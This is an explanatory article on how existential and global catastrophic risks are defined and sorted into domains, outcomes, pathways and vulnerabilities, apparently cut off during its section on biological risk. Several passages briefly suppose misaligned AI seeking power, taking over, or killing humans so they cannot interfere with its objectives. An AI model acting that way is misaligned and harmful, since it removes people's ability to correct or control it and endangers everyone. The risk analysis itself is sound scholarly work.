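# How existential and catastrophic risks are divided into domains

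## What is an existential or catastrophic risk, and what is a risk domain?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, from which humanity might still recover. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appear in most discussions of both. Researchers and governments group such risks into domains. A domain is a named set of risks, such as biological or nuclear risk, that the same specialists study and the same institutions try to manage.

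A risk's domain is separate from its scale, and most events within any domain are nowhere near catastrophic. Sundaram and Mani (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, applies to a small attack as much as to one that could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Bostrom's grid and Ord's three outcomes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each of them would fare) and its probability. Scope and intensity alone give a grid of six cells:

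| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

People recover from endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, even when it is terrible. Terminal harm kills its victims or permanently cripples them. For a single person, Bostrom counts both death and life imprisonment as terminal. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

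Whether humanity could recover decides most of the hard cases. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The same empire would be an existential risk if it never ended. Bostrom uses probability to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. So he calls the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk, because there was some worry then that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have.

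In *The precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He divides these catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: human extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or unrecoverable dystopia. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but have no civilization and no way to rebuild it. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described survivors on a ruined planet who remain foragers forever. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Ord's example in the same interview was a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and enslaves its people.

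The words "permanent" and "potential" matter here, and both are hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers several alternatives and argues against defining existential catastrophe as the end of the human species, because the species must die out eventually and its evolution into a different species need not be a loss. That definition also leaves out collapse and dystopia. If the definition instead depends on the value an event actually destroys, people living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not tell whether an existential catastrophe had occurred, since the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards defining it by the loss of expected value, which is roughly how much worse the whole future looks, on the available evidence, if the event happens. A takeover could then count as an existential catastrophe before anyone has proof that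 it will last.

### Where "catastrophic" begins

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous", because people would first have to agree on what humanity's long-term potential is. They prefer to work with extinction and death tolls. Death tolls are easier to state, but authors disagree widely about what the threshold should be.

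Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely defined a global catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as enough, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, and saw no need for an exact line in between. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Kemp and colleagues raised it to a quarter, or about 2 billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They used the 10% threshold for a lesser category, "global decimation". Some AI laws set thresholds far below all of these.

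Past pandemics show how much the choice of threshold matters. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and as many as 20 million by the upper estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite, so whether it passes the 2008 threshold depends on the count used. The 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4% of humanity, which is well above the 2008 threshold but below the 10% and 25% thresholds. The Black Death passes 10% on any account. Sundaram and Mani put the loss at more than half of the world's population, while HuffPost, in an article on the 2016 report, put it nearer to one in six. The larger figure looks more like an estimate for Europe alone. If it were right for the world, the Black Death would also pass the 25% threshold, which Kemp and colleagues chose to represent an unprecedented loss. They call both of their thresholds partly arbitrary.

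Authors also differ on whether existential risks are a kind of global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat them as the most severe subset. Sundaram and Mani, in their working definition, use "global catastrophic" only for events from which the world can recover. This second usage has the practical advantage of giving each event one label.

### Parfit's comparison

Whether recovery deserves so much attention is a moral question, and the best-known argument that it does comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but that the difference between the two wars is much greater. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least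 another billion years. Killing everyone would end a history that the survivors of the other war could continue.

The comparison holds only if the survivors could rebuild. If they could not, the war that kills 99% of people would also be an existential catastrophe, of the type called unrecoverable collapse.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes the passage and estimates how many lives are at stake. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether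 the person already exists or might only be born in the distant future. Philosophers who reject Parfit's ranking usually reject one of these assumptions.

On a "person-affecting" view, for instance, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be harmed. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it harms the people alive at the time, and the step from 99% to 100% looks much smaller. Greaves mentions two other grounds for doubt. Some philosophers give reducing suffering strong priority over increasing happiness, and others think that humans do so much harm to animals that an early end to humanity would be a gain.

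A review of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related view, the procreation asymmetry: it is bad to create a miserable life, but it is not good to create a happy one. A long future would contain many miserable lives, and on this view the happy ones could not make up for them. Someone who holds it might even prefer a peaceful extinction, as long as it did not cut short the lives of people who want to go on living. Ord replies that the asymmetry may be false, and that a humanity that survives can still choose to end later, while extinction cannot be undone. The reviewer answers that survival may also be irreversible, because humanity could become trapped in a dystopia that it could not escape even by going extinct.

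That answer weakens Ord's reply, but it does not show that extinction would be acceptable. These positions change the order of priorities, though none of them makes the death of billions a small matter. The reviewer sees wider moral agreement on avoiding a permanent dystopia than on reducing existential risk in general, so someone who doubts Parfit's ranking may still worry a great deal about permanent tyranny while giving less extra weight to the difference between near-extinction and extinction.

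### One pandemic, five terms

Definitions based on outcomes don't specify how those outcomes come about, and prevention depends on knowing how. For example, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) summarises a scenario called "wildfire", in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and policing until civilization collapses.

The *hazard* is whatever starts the harm, here a modified virus that escapes from a laboratory. The *pathway* is the chain of steps that follows. Workers at power stations and food depots fall ill, or stay at home out of fear. Water pumps stop when the power fails, shops run empty, and people who never caught the virus die of thirst and hunger. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets the hazard do so much damage, such as a city with only a few days' food in store or a power grid that depends on a few specialists. With larger stocks, and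 protective equipment for those specialists, the same virus would do far less harm.

The *outcome* is the state humanity is left in afterwards. A global catastrophe is existential if the survivors can never rebuild, but not if they rebuild within a few generations. Extinction is harder to cause, because a disease would have to infect nearly everyone on Earth and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of a natural pandemic being the main cause of human extinction. They find it more plausible that disease would contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

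A *risk factor* is a condition, such as hostility between great powers, that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. In a pandemic, rival governments might hide the first cases from each other or refuse to share a vaccine, and their hostility might have led one of them to engineer the virus. Ord uses the term for conditions that cut across the threats usually listed separately, and told Fitch that ruling out great-power war for the coming century might remove a tenth of all existential risk. Vulnerabilities and risk factors overlap, but a vulnerability lies in the system that the hazard strikes, whereas a risk factor can also make the hazard itself more likely.

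Disaster researchers sometimes summarize part of this as hazard × vulnerability = risk. Sundaram and Mani describe a version by Liu and colleagues in which an extreme value of either term can be enough to create an existential risk, so a moderate hazard becomes one if the world is vulnerable enough. Kemp and colleagues use four components: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In the pandemic, exposure would be the number of people the virus can reach. Response covers everything people do about it, including measures that make matters worse.

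### The eight domains

A common working list has eight domains:

- Biological risk is the risk of mass harm from pathogens or other biological agents, whether they arise in nature, escape by accident or come from an attack.
- Cyber risk comes from attacks on computer systems and on the services that depend on them, such as electricity and payments.
- Nuclear risk comes from the use of nuclear weapons, including the effects on climate and harvests that might follow a large exchange.
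- Epistemic risk is the risk that a society loses its ability to find out what is true and to act on shared knowledge.
- Authoritarian lock-in is the risk that an oppressive regime becomes almost impossible to remove.
- Misaligned AI is the risk from AI systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend.
- Concentration of power through AI is the risk that a very small group uses AI to gain decisive political, military or economic power.
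- Unknown threats are those that nobody has yet described.

No single author or institution uses exactly these eight domains. A similar published list appears in BlueDot Impact's *Overview of AI risk exacerbation*, a course text on older dangers that AI could make worse. It lists bioterrorism, disinformation and the institutional dysfunction it causes, misuse of concentrated power, nuclear and conventional war, other coordination failures, and unknown risks. It does not list cyber attack or lock-in separately, and the course covers newer dangers from AI elsewhere.

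Other lists are quite different. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin, 2015) includes asteroid impact, super-volcanoes and "future bad global governance". The blog post *What could go wrong?* describes work by Tähtinen and colleagues, who went through 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises.

Compared with these, the eight domains clearly omit climate change and every natural hazard except disease. Bostrom's 2013 article gives a reason to leave out the natural hazards, which is that humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred. That reasoning does not apply to man-made climate change, but Ord told Fitch that climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct existential threat. As a risk factor, it can worsen the risks in several of the eight domains without having its own.

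The domains on the list are also named for different things. "Biological", "cyber" and "nuclear" refer to the means of harm. "Misaligned AI" refers to who or what causes it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* makes the same distinction, separating harm that people do with AI from a takeover by an AI system that seeks power for itself. Lock-in is a result, and in its worst form it is Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. Epistemic risk is named for what is damaged, a society's shared knowledge. Concentration of power through AI combines a result with the means of reaching it. The last entry is defined only by what people have not thought of yet; Bostrom's 2002 list of ways in which humanity might die out already included "something unforeseen".

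Suppose a misaligned AI system designed the virus in the pandemic above, and a government that took emergency powers to fight it never gave them up. An epidemiologist would call this a biological risk, an AI researcher would call it a risk from misaligned AI, and a political scientist might call it authoritarian lock-in. All three would be right, so adding up their separate estimates would count one catastrophe three times.

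## In what ways can these risks be sorted?

Researchers sort catastrophes by domain, but also by the resulting state of humanity, the systems that break down, the defences that fail, and the weaknesses that let the harm through. Aird's *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* treats domain, outcome and pathway as separate, though every catastrophe has all three.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes two imaginary nuclear wars. They are a good test of ways to sort risks, because a list of domains puts both under nuclear risk. In the false-alarm war, an early-warning system malfunctions, and a nuclear power launches its missiles because it wrongly believes it is about to be destroyed. Smoke from the burning cities blocks the sun, and the cold and hunger of this "nuclear winter" kill everyone. In the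 escalated war, a conventional conflict grows until the two sides use nuclear weapons on purpose. Some people survive but never rebuild, and eventually they are wiped out by another disaster that an advanced civilization could easily have avoided.

### By outcome

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper":

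- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to reach "posthumanity". This is Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is an extremely narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
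- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

In Bostrom's terms, the false-alarm war is a bang, and the escalated war is a crunch as long as some people remain alive. He places nuclear war second in his rough ranking of bangs by probability, and mentions it again when he introduces crunches, as a disaster that people might survive without ever recovering. One reason they might not recover is that earlier generations would already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

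Sorting by outcome groups hazards that have little else in common. Bostrom's bangs include an engineered virus, an asteroid and a swarm of self-replicating robots. Sorting this way also puts a hazard in more than one category if it could end in more than one way. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, appears twice on Bostrom's 2002 list. He includes it among the bangs because its goals could lead it to destroy humanity. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He also lists it as a shriek, in which a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and shapes the posthuman world according to its faulty goals.

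A stifling world government is also on the list twice. It causes a crunch if, for example, a fundamentalist movement comes to rule the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and stops progress before anyone reaches the posthuman stage. It causes a shriek if it rules a posthuman world but allows only a small part of the good possible there. Bostrom adds that a small group could set up this second kind of government by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

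The class of a world government therefore depends on whether humanity has reached the posthuman stage when the regime becomes permanent. What counts as posthuman can be hard to judge. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence that held humanity back forever would be a shriek, unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself.

The definition of a shriek also depends on the word "desirable", so people have to agree on what is desirable before they can tell which futures are shrieks. If a good future must include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth arrival at posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies had kept them from dying permanently. Bostrom raises this problem but does not resolve it.

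In his 2013 article, Bostrom used four other classes, which depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity" and what happens if it does. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable levels. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches it. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably bad. In a subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

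These classes roughly match the older four but leave fewer gaps. If birth rates fell until the last people died out a thousand years from now, the decline would be too slow for a bang, and it would be a crunch only while someone was still alive. In the 2013 scheme it is plainly human extinction. The escalated war is still hard to classify, since it looks like permanent stagnation while the survivors live and like extinction afterwards. Under Ord's three outcomes, it could similarly be either unrecoverable collapse or extinction. Most people would probably choose collapse, because the war did the decisive damage and the later disaster only killed those who were left.

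A more recent proposal, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), describes the end state along three dimensions: whether humans survive biologically, whether they keep enough civilizational capacity (the knowledge, organization and technology needed for a viable future), and whether they keep meaningful agency (real influence over where civilization goes). It counts the permanent loss of any one of these as an existential endpoint. The scheme is for catastrophes that AI helps cause, but it could describe the two wars equally well. The false-alarm war takes away all three, while the escalated war at first takes away only capacity, and perhaps agency, depending on whether scattered survivors who govern their own villages still count as having influence over civilization.

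Sienicki and Sienicki's main addition to Ord's list is the loss of agency. Life in an unrecoverable dystopia is terrible, but they also include the case of a large, healthy and prosperous population that can never again change the decisions AI systems make for it. They acknowledge that calling this an existential catastrophe requires a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter. They also warn that a description of the world at one moment cannot show that a loss is permanent, because two societies could look equally helpless when only one of them could recover.

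Sienicki and Sienicki count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume that humanity's future prospects would disappear too. Someone who thinks that descendants or other successors could carry those prospects forward would have to change the classification. Greaves also noted that the end of the species need not be a loss if something worthwhile follows it.

### By the system that fails and the way the failure spreads

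Risks can also be sorted by how a catastrophe unfolds, which these outcome classes don't explain. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three parts: the critical systems it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failures to prevent or mitigate it.

A critical system is one whose disturbance, beyond some limit, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in a hierarchy of seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. People depend directly on the systems near the bottom, such as working cells and organs. Systems near the top, such as food supply and health care, keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks.

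Damage to a critical system in one region, such as a failed harvest in one country, becomes part of a global catastrophe only if something spreads it further. The mechanisms of spread fall into three groups. The first is natural processes that work on a global scale, such as winds and ocean currents. The second is networks that people have built, such as air travel and the internet. The third is replicators, which copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms, and ideas that encourage people to pass them on. Mechanisms often combine, as when an aeroplane transports a mosquito that carries a disease.

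Prevention can fail at levels ranging from individuals to whole countries. A person may think only of the short term, an institution may have bad incentives, and governments may be unable to cooperate because of old conflicts. Avin and colleagues give the Fukushima nuclear accident as a smaller example. An earthquake and tsunami triggered the accident, but the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting the industry.

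To show how the first two dimensions work together, Avin and colleagues place eight scenarios in a table, with critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other:

- asteroid impact
- volcanic super-eruption
- natural pandemic
- ecosystem collapse
- nuclear war
- a bioengineered pathogen
- weaponised AI
- geoengineering termination shock, the rapid warming that could follow if a project to cool the planet suddenly stopped

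One scenario can occupy several cells, and colours show how many scenarios share each cell. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war are grouped together, although asteroids come from space, eruptions from underground and nuclear war from governments. Each could put enough dust or smoke into the air to block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail across the world, and far more people might starve than died in the original event.

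Someone who studies only asteroids might spend the whole budget on deflecting them, and someone who studies only nuclear war might spend it on disarmament. Considering the three threats together strengthens the case for producing food without sunlight, which would help after any of them. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that works against several risks still has to compete on cost, effectiveness and the probability of each risk.

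Nuclear war has only one entry in the table, so both imaginary wars share it. Only the false-alarm war belongs next to the asteroid, because its nuclear winter kills everyone. The escalated war may not cause a nuclear winter. In that case, its victims would lose power, transport, medicine and government, but their fields would still get sunlight. A stockpile of food would keep some of them alive but would not restore the lost industries.

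Adding the failures of prevention would separate the wars more clearly. A war caused by a faulty warning system involves an institution that failed to maintain the system or check its signals, while a war caused by escalation involves rival states that could not settle a dispute. Avin and colleagues leave this third dimension out of the table because it divides scenarios too finely. Their example is the entry for natural pandemics, which covers both an outbreak that governments missed because they spent too little on monitoring animal diseases and one that escaped from a laboratory by accident. Both outbreaks harm the body in the same way but need largely different remedies.

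### By the defence that fails

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify human extinction risks by how they get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. A catastrophe must get through all three to cause extinction, so they classify each risk by its origin, by how it scales up, and by its "endgame", the way it finally reaches everybody.

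| Phase | Class | How it gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | nobody causes it | an asteroid |
| Origin | Unseen | a few people cause it without knowing the danger | a physics experiment with unexpected effects |
| Origin | Accident | a few people know the danger but do not intend the harm | a pathogen escaping from a laboratory |
| Origin | Malicious | a few people intend the harm | terrorists releasing a virus |
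| Origin | Latent | many people cause it without knowing the danger | burning fossil fuels, if the climate is far more sensitive than expected |
| Origin | Commons | many people know the danger and carry on | failure to cooperate against global warming |
| Origin | Conflict | many people harm others deliberately | a world war |
| Scaling | Large | the damage is global from the start | an asteroid |
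| Scaling | Leverage | one or a few steps multiply the damage enormously | an order to launch nuclear missiles |
| Scaling | Cascading | the damage grows through many moderate steps | an epidemic |
| Endgame | Ubiquity | it is everywhere that people are or could be | a deadly burst of gamma rays |
| Endgame | Vector | people carry it with them | a virus with a long incubation period |
| Endgame | Agency | somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone | an AI system that hunts down survivors |
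| Endgame | Habitat | the environment can no longer support people | years without harvests |
| Endgame | Capability | society permanently loses an ability that it needs in order to last | a collapse without recovery |

The seven origins are distinguished by how many people it takes to cause the harm and by what those people know and want. "A few" can mean anything from one person to a company or a military unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary with "many" somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people, and think few plausible risks fall near it.

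Both wars scale by leverage, because the weapons allow a handful of people to destroy cities within an hour or so. The false-alarm war starts as an accident and ends as a habitat risk, while the escalated war starts as a conflict and ends as a capability risk. Better sensors and more time to check an alarm would help prevent the false-alarm war, but they would do little about two governments that choose to escalate.

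Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same method to misaligned AI. They imagine a system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and then kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. They classify this as an unseen risk at its origin, because the developers did not foresee it, and as an agency risk in the endgame, because the system intends to kill everyone. The phase at which intent affects the classification therefore depends on who has the intent.

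#### Multiplying the three layers

For any single risk, the probability of extinction within a given period is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it occurs, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. Because g and e are conditional, multiplying the three probabilities is correct even if the layers tend to fail together.

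Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous virus has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of becoming global, and that a global catastrophe of this kind has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Then p = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three probabilities lowers p to 1 in 10,000.

A cut of a fixed size, however, lowers p more when the layer's probability is already small. Taking half a percentage point off c, from 20% to 19.5%, lowers p by only a fortieth, while taking the same amount off e, from 1% to 0.5%, halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with the money they have.

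When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is usually hard. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so there is little point in paying for a response between the impact and the worldwide effects. The money would do more good if spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for the years afterwards. Where prevention, response and resilience all have a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. A small budget may be best spent on a single layer.

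The formula treats the layers as separate, but planners often can't improve one without affecting another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the virus but might also delay research on a treatment. The formula also deals with one risk at a time, although one disaster can weaken the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history followed a terrorist attack at a different airport. Planes were rerouted to a second airport, where congestion forced aircraft to taxi on the runway that others were using for take-off, and two of them collided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore leave open whether it is better to work on particular risks or on risk factors, such as poor global governance, that weaken every layer.

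### By weakness

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, argue that it is not enough to study hazards. They think that researchers have looked too hard for single spectacular events and too little at the ordinary weaknesses that could let a modest shock bring civilization down. Their formula is

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

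The hazard is "what kills us", the vulnerability is "how we die", and exposure is where the two meet. For example, buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability, and putting them in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. Liu and colleagues give no units for the three terms, so nobody can use this formula to calculate a probability, as they can with p = c × g × e. It is more useful as a reminder that reducing any one of the three reduces the risk.

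They then sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as our constant need for food, water and air.
- Passive vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted. The world has no complete defence against asteroids, for instance, and too few institutions for managing a global crisis.
- Active vulnerabilities are by-products of things that people have done carelessly, such as growing the same few crops everywhere or using computer chips with the same security flaw all over the world.
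- Intended vulnerabilities are ones that somebody keeps on purpose. Intelligence services sometimes find a flaw in important software and leave it unrepaired, so that they can use it against a rival later.

Two of the authors' examples fit their headings badly. They list misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability, although the developers of a misaligned system by definition did not intend its goals. They also admit that passive and active vulnerabilities are hard to tell apart in institutions. A government that ignores a known danger has failed to act, but may also have been reckless.

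Exposure has four similar types. Some of it comes from living on a planet that asteroids can hit. People create the rest indirectly, directly as a side effect of something like clearing forests, or deliberately. Liu and colleagues use the rebuilding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina as an everyday example of deliberate exposure. The US government spent billions on a site it knew would remain unsafe, because people had other good reasons to live there.

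Both nuclear wars depend on a deliberate exposure, since governments keep nuclear weapons to deter each other. The false-alarm war also needs an intended vulnerability. Under a policy of "launch on warning", a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Governments adopt this policy knowing that the sensors can be wrong. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who explained that some danger of this sort always remains because the weapons "would not deter anybody" if there were no chance of them going off.

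The weaknesses behind the escalated war are more ordinary. The two sides have no institution that can stop the crisis (a passive vulnerability), and their societies depend on centralised power grids and long supply chains that survivors could not repair (an active vulnerability). These weaknesses would make many other disasters worse too. Liu and colleagues warn that preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would achieve little if social strife or ecological collapse destroyed the same fragile society a few decades later.

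### Exclusive, exhaustive and useful

A good classification should be exclusive, so that no case falls into two categories, and exhaustive, so that every case falls into one. It should also help people decide what to do. No scheme described here does well on all three criteria.

Many apparent overlaps arise when people classify a hazard by name, because the scheme is meant for complete scenarios. "Nuclear war" fits several of Bostrom's classes, but the false-alarm war fits only one. Similarly, the 2002 list could consistently include superintelligence twice because the two entries describe different futures. Bostrom's 2013 classes come closest to being mutually exclusive. A complete scenario can be classified by asking whether humanity reached technological maturity and then, if it didn't, whether it died out, or, if it did, whether things went wrong afterwards.

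In the other schemes, even a complete scenario can fit more than one class. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe global warming as a commons risk that borders on a latent one, because people understood the danger only gradually. They also say that a catastrophe that kills 99.9999% of people is strictly an indirect risk, since the few thousand survivors might still recover. But anything that kills so many must be able to reach nearly everyone, so the direct classes are relevant too. Sienicki and Sienicki accept overlap from the start, since extinction also ends civilization and agency.

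Categories need to be exclusive if their probabilities will be added up, but they can overlap if the goal is to find weak points. For example, if the power grid appears under four headings, that is a good reason to repair it.

It is easier to cover every risk with categories that come from a logical division than with a list of examples. The seven origins in *Defence in Depth* should cover almost anything, because they are divided by whether people cause a disaster and, if so, whether they know the danger. The endgame classes have a small gap, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues dismiss the possibility that a disaster reaches everyone by sheer bad luck as too unlikely. Avin and colleagues doubt that a complete list of catastrophic risks is possible, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that theirs is complete. Bostrom included a catch-all category in each of his four lists in 2002.

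A larger gap arises because some schemes focus on extinction or mass death. A permanent tyranny that kills few of its subjects has no clear place in *Defence in Depth*, which is about extinction. It could count only as a capability risk, if the regime made society so rigid that humanity eventually died out. Avin and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that kill a large part of the population, so their scheme would probably leave it out too. Authoritarian lock-in and concentration of power through AI therefore fit best in the outcome schemes, where they can count as a crunch, a shriek, a flawed realisation or a permanent loss of agency.

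Those outcome schemes are the least helpful for deciding what to do. They show what is at stake, and how much worse it is to lose something forever than for a century, but there is no general method for preventing bangs. The scheme of Avin and colleagues helps in finding a single measure that works against several hazards and in deciding which experts to consult. The types of vulnerability in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, so they are a natural starting point for lawyers and regulators.

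Aird considers the *Defence in Depth* scheme probably the most useful of those that describe pathways, and that seems right for practical planning. It sorts risks by how people could stop them, so most of its classes suggest a remedy. Fail-safe designs and compulsory insurance can reduce accidents, international agreements can reduce conflicts, and isolated, self-sufficient communities may escape a disease that people carry with them. The remedies for the false-alarm war are more reliable warnings, more time before a launch, and food that grows without sunlight. Those for the escalated war are diplomacy and ways to preserve the knowledge and tools survivors would need to rebuild. Reducing the number of nuclear weapons would help against both.

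## What defines the biological, nuclear and cyber domains?

Most specialists work on pathogens, nuclear weapons or computer security rather than on outcomes or layers of defence, and the biological, nuclear and cyber domains are named after these means of harm. These labels are usually easy to apply because they depend only on what caused the damage. An outbreak of plague, for example, is a biological event whether it started in a forest or a laboratory.

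Pathogens, nuclear weapons and malicious software differ in how directly they kill. A pathogen can kill millions of people without anything else going wrong. A nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people through blast and fire, but in the most pessimistic studies far more starve afterwards, many of them in countries that no missile hit. Malicious software physically harms almost nobody until something else stops working, such as a power grid or a hospital, so cyber risk is less clearly a domain in the same sense as the other two.

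### Biological risk

At the largest scale, biological risk comes mostly from infectious disease. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents to assess which countries would best withstand global catastrophes. They describe a global catastrophic biological risk as widespread infectious disease that causes mass casualties and severely disrupts society across a continent or the world. Direct deaths could reach hundreds of millions or more, and more people would die as hospitals closed, supply chains broke and farms produced less.

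Biological harm can become global through infection. A pathogen copies itself in its victims, so a few cases can grow into a pandemic without further effort by whoever released it. Toxins such as ricin also come from living things, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers them, but they can't copy themselves. A toxin attack is therefore biological in law, although it has almost no way of becoming a global catastrophe.

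The biological domain excludes chemical weapons, even though the same people may want both kinds. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and also carried out attacks with a nerve agent, which is a chemical. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the cult as a notable example of a group with a near-apocalyptic ideology. They expect such groups to be rare, but advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment that a group would need for a biological weapon.

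A pathogen can be a biological risk without infecting people. One that destroyed a staple crop could starve millions, but it fits awkwardly into a definition based on disease and casualties. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss the loss of species and ecosystems alongside climate change rather than with biological risks, although such losses are just as biological in the everyday sense.

#### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

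Covid-19 belongs in the biological domain whether or not it escaped from a laboratory, and doctors could treat patients without knowing its origin. The origin of a pandemic can remain unknown for years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk about how the risks had changed since his 2020 book, Ord describes credible investigations of Covid-19 as about evenly split on whether it came from a laboratory.

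Many defences work against both natural and engineered diseases, which is a good reason to keep the two in one domain. Ord is enthusiastic about sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients, waste water or airport air, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone knows what to look for. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could then slow its spread. How to prevent the first infection, however, depends on the disease's origin. It could require health officials to monitor farm animals, laboratories to improve their safety procedures, or intelligence services to find people planning an attack.

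The usual division into natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks also mixes up where a pathogen comes from with how it gets out. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more deadly or easier to catch, often to learn how to protect people from it. If that pathogen escaped, the outbreak would be accidental even though the pathogen was engineered. A terrorist could also release a natural pathogen on purpose.

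In the worst outcomes, whether people modified the pathogen may matter more than whether they meant to release it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise two scenarios by Gopal and colleagues in which disease leads to the collapse of civilization. One is the "wildfire" pandemic described earlier. In the other, called "stealth", a pathogen with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before people develop symptoms. Gopal and colleagues think both would most likely involve a modified agent, but the release could be accidental or deliberate.

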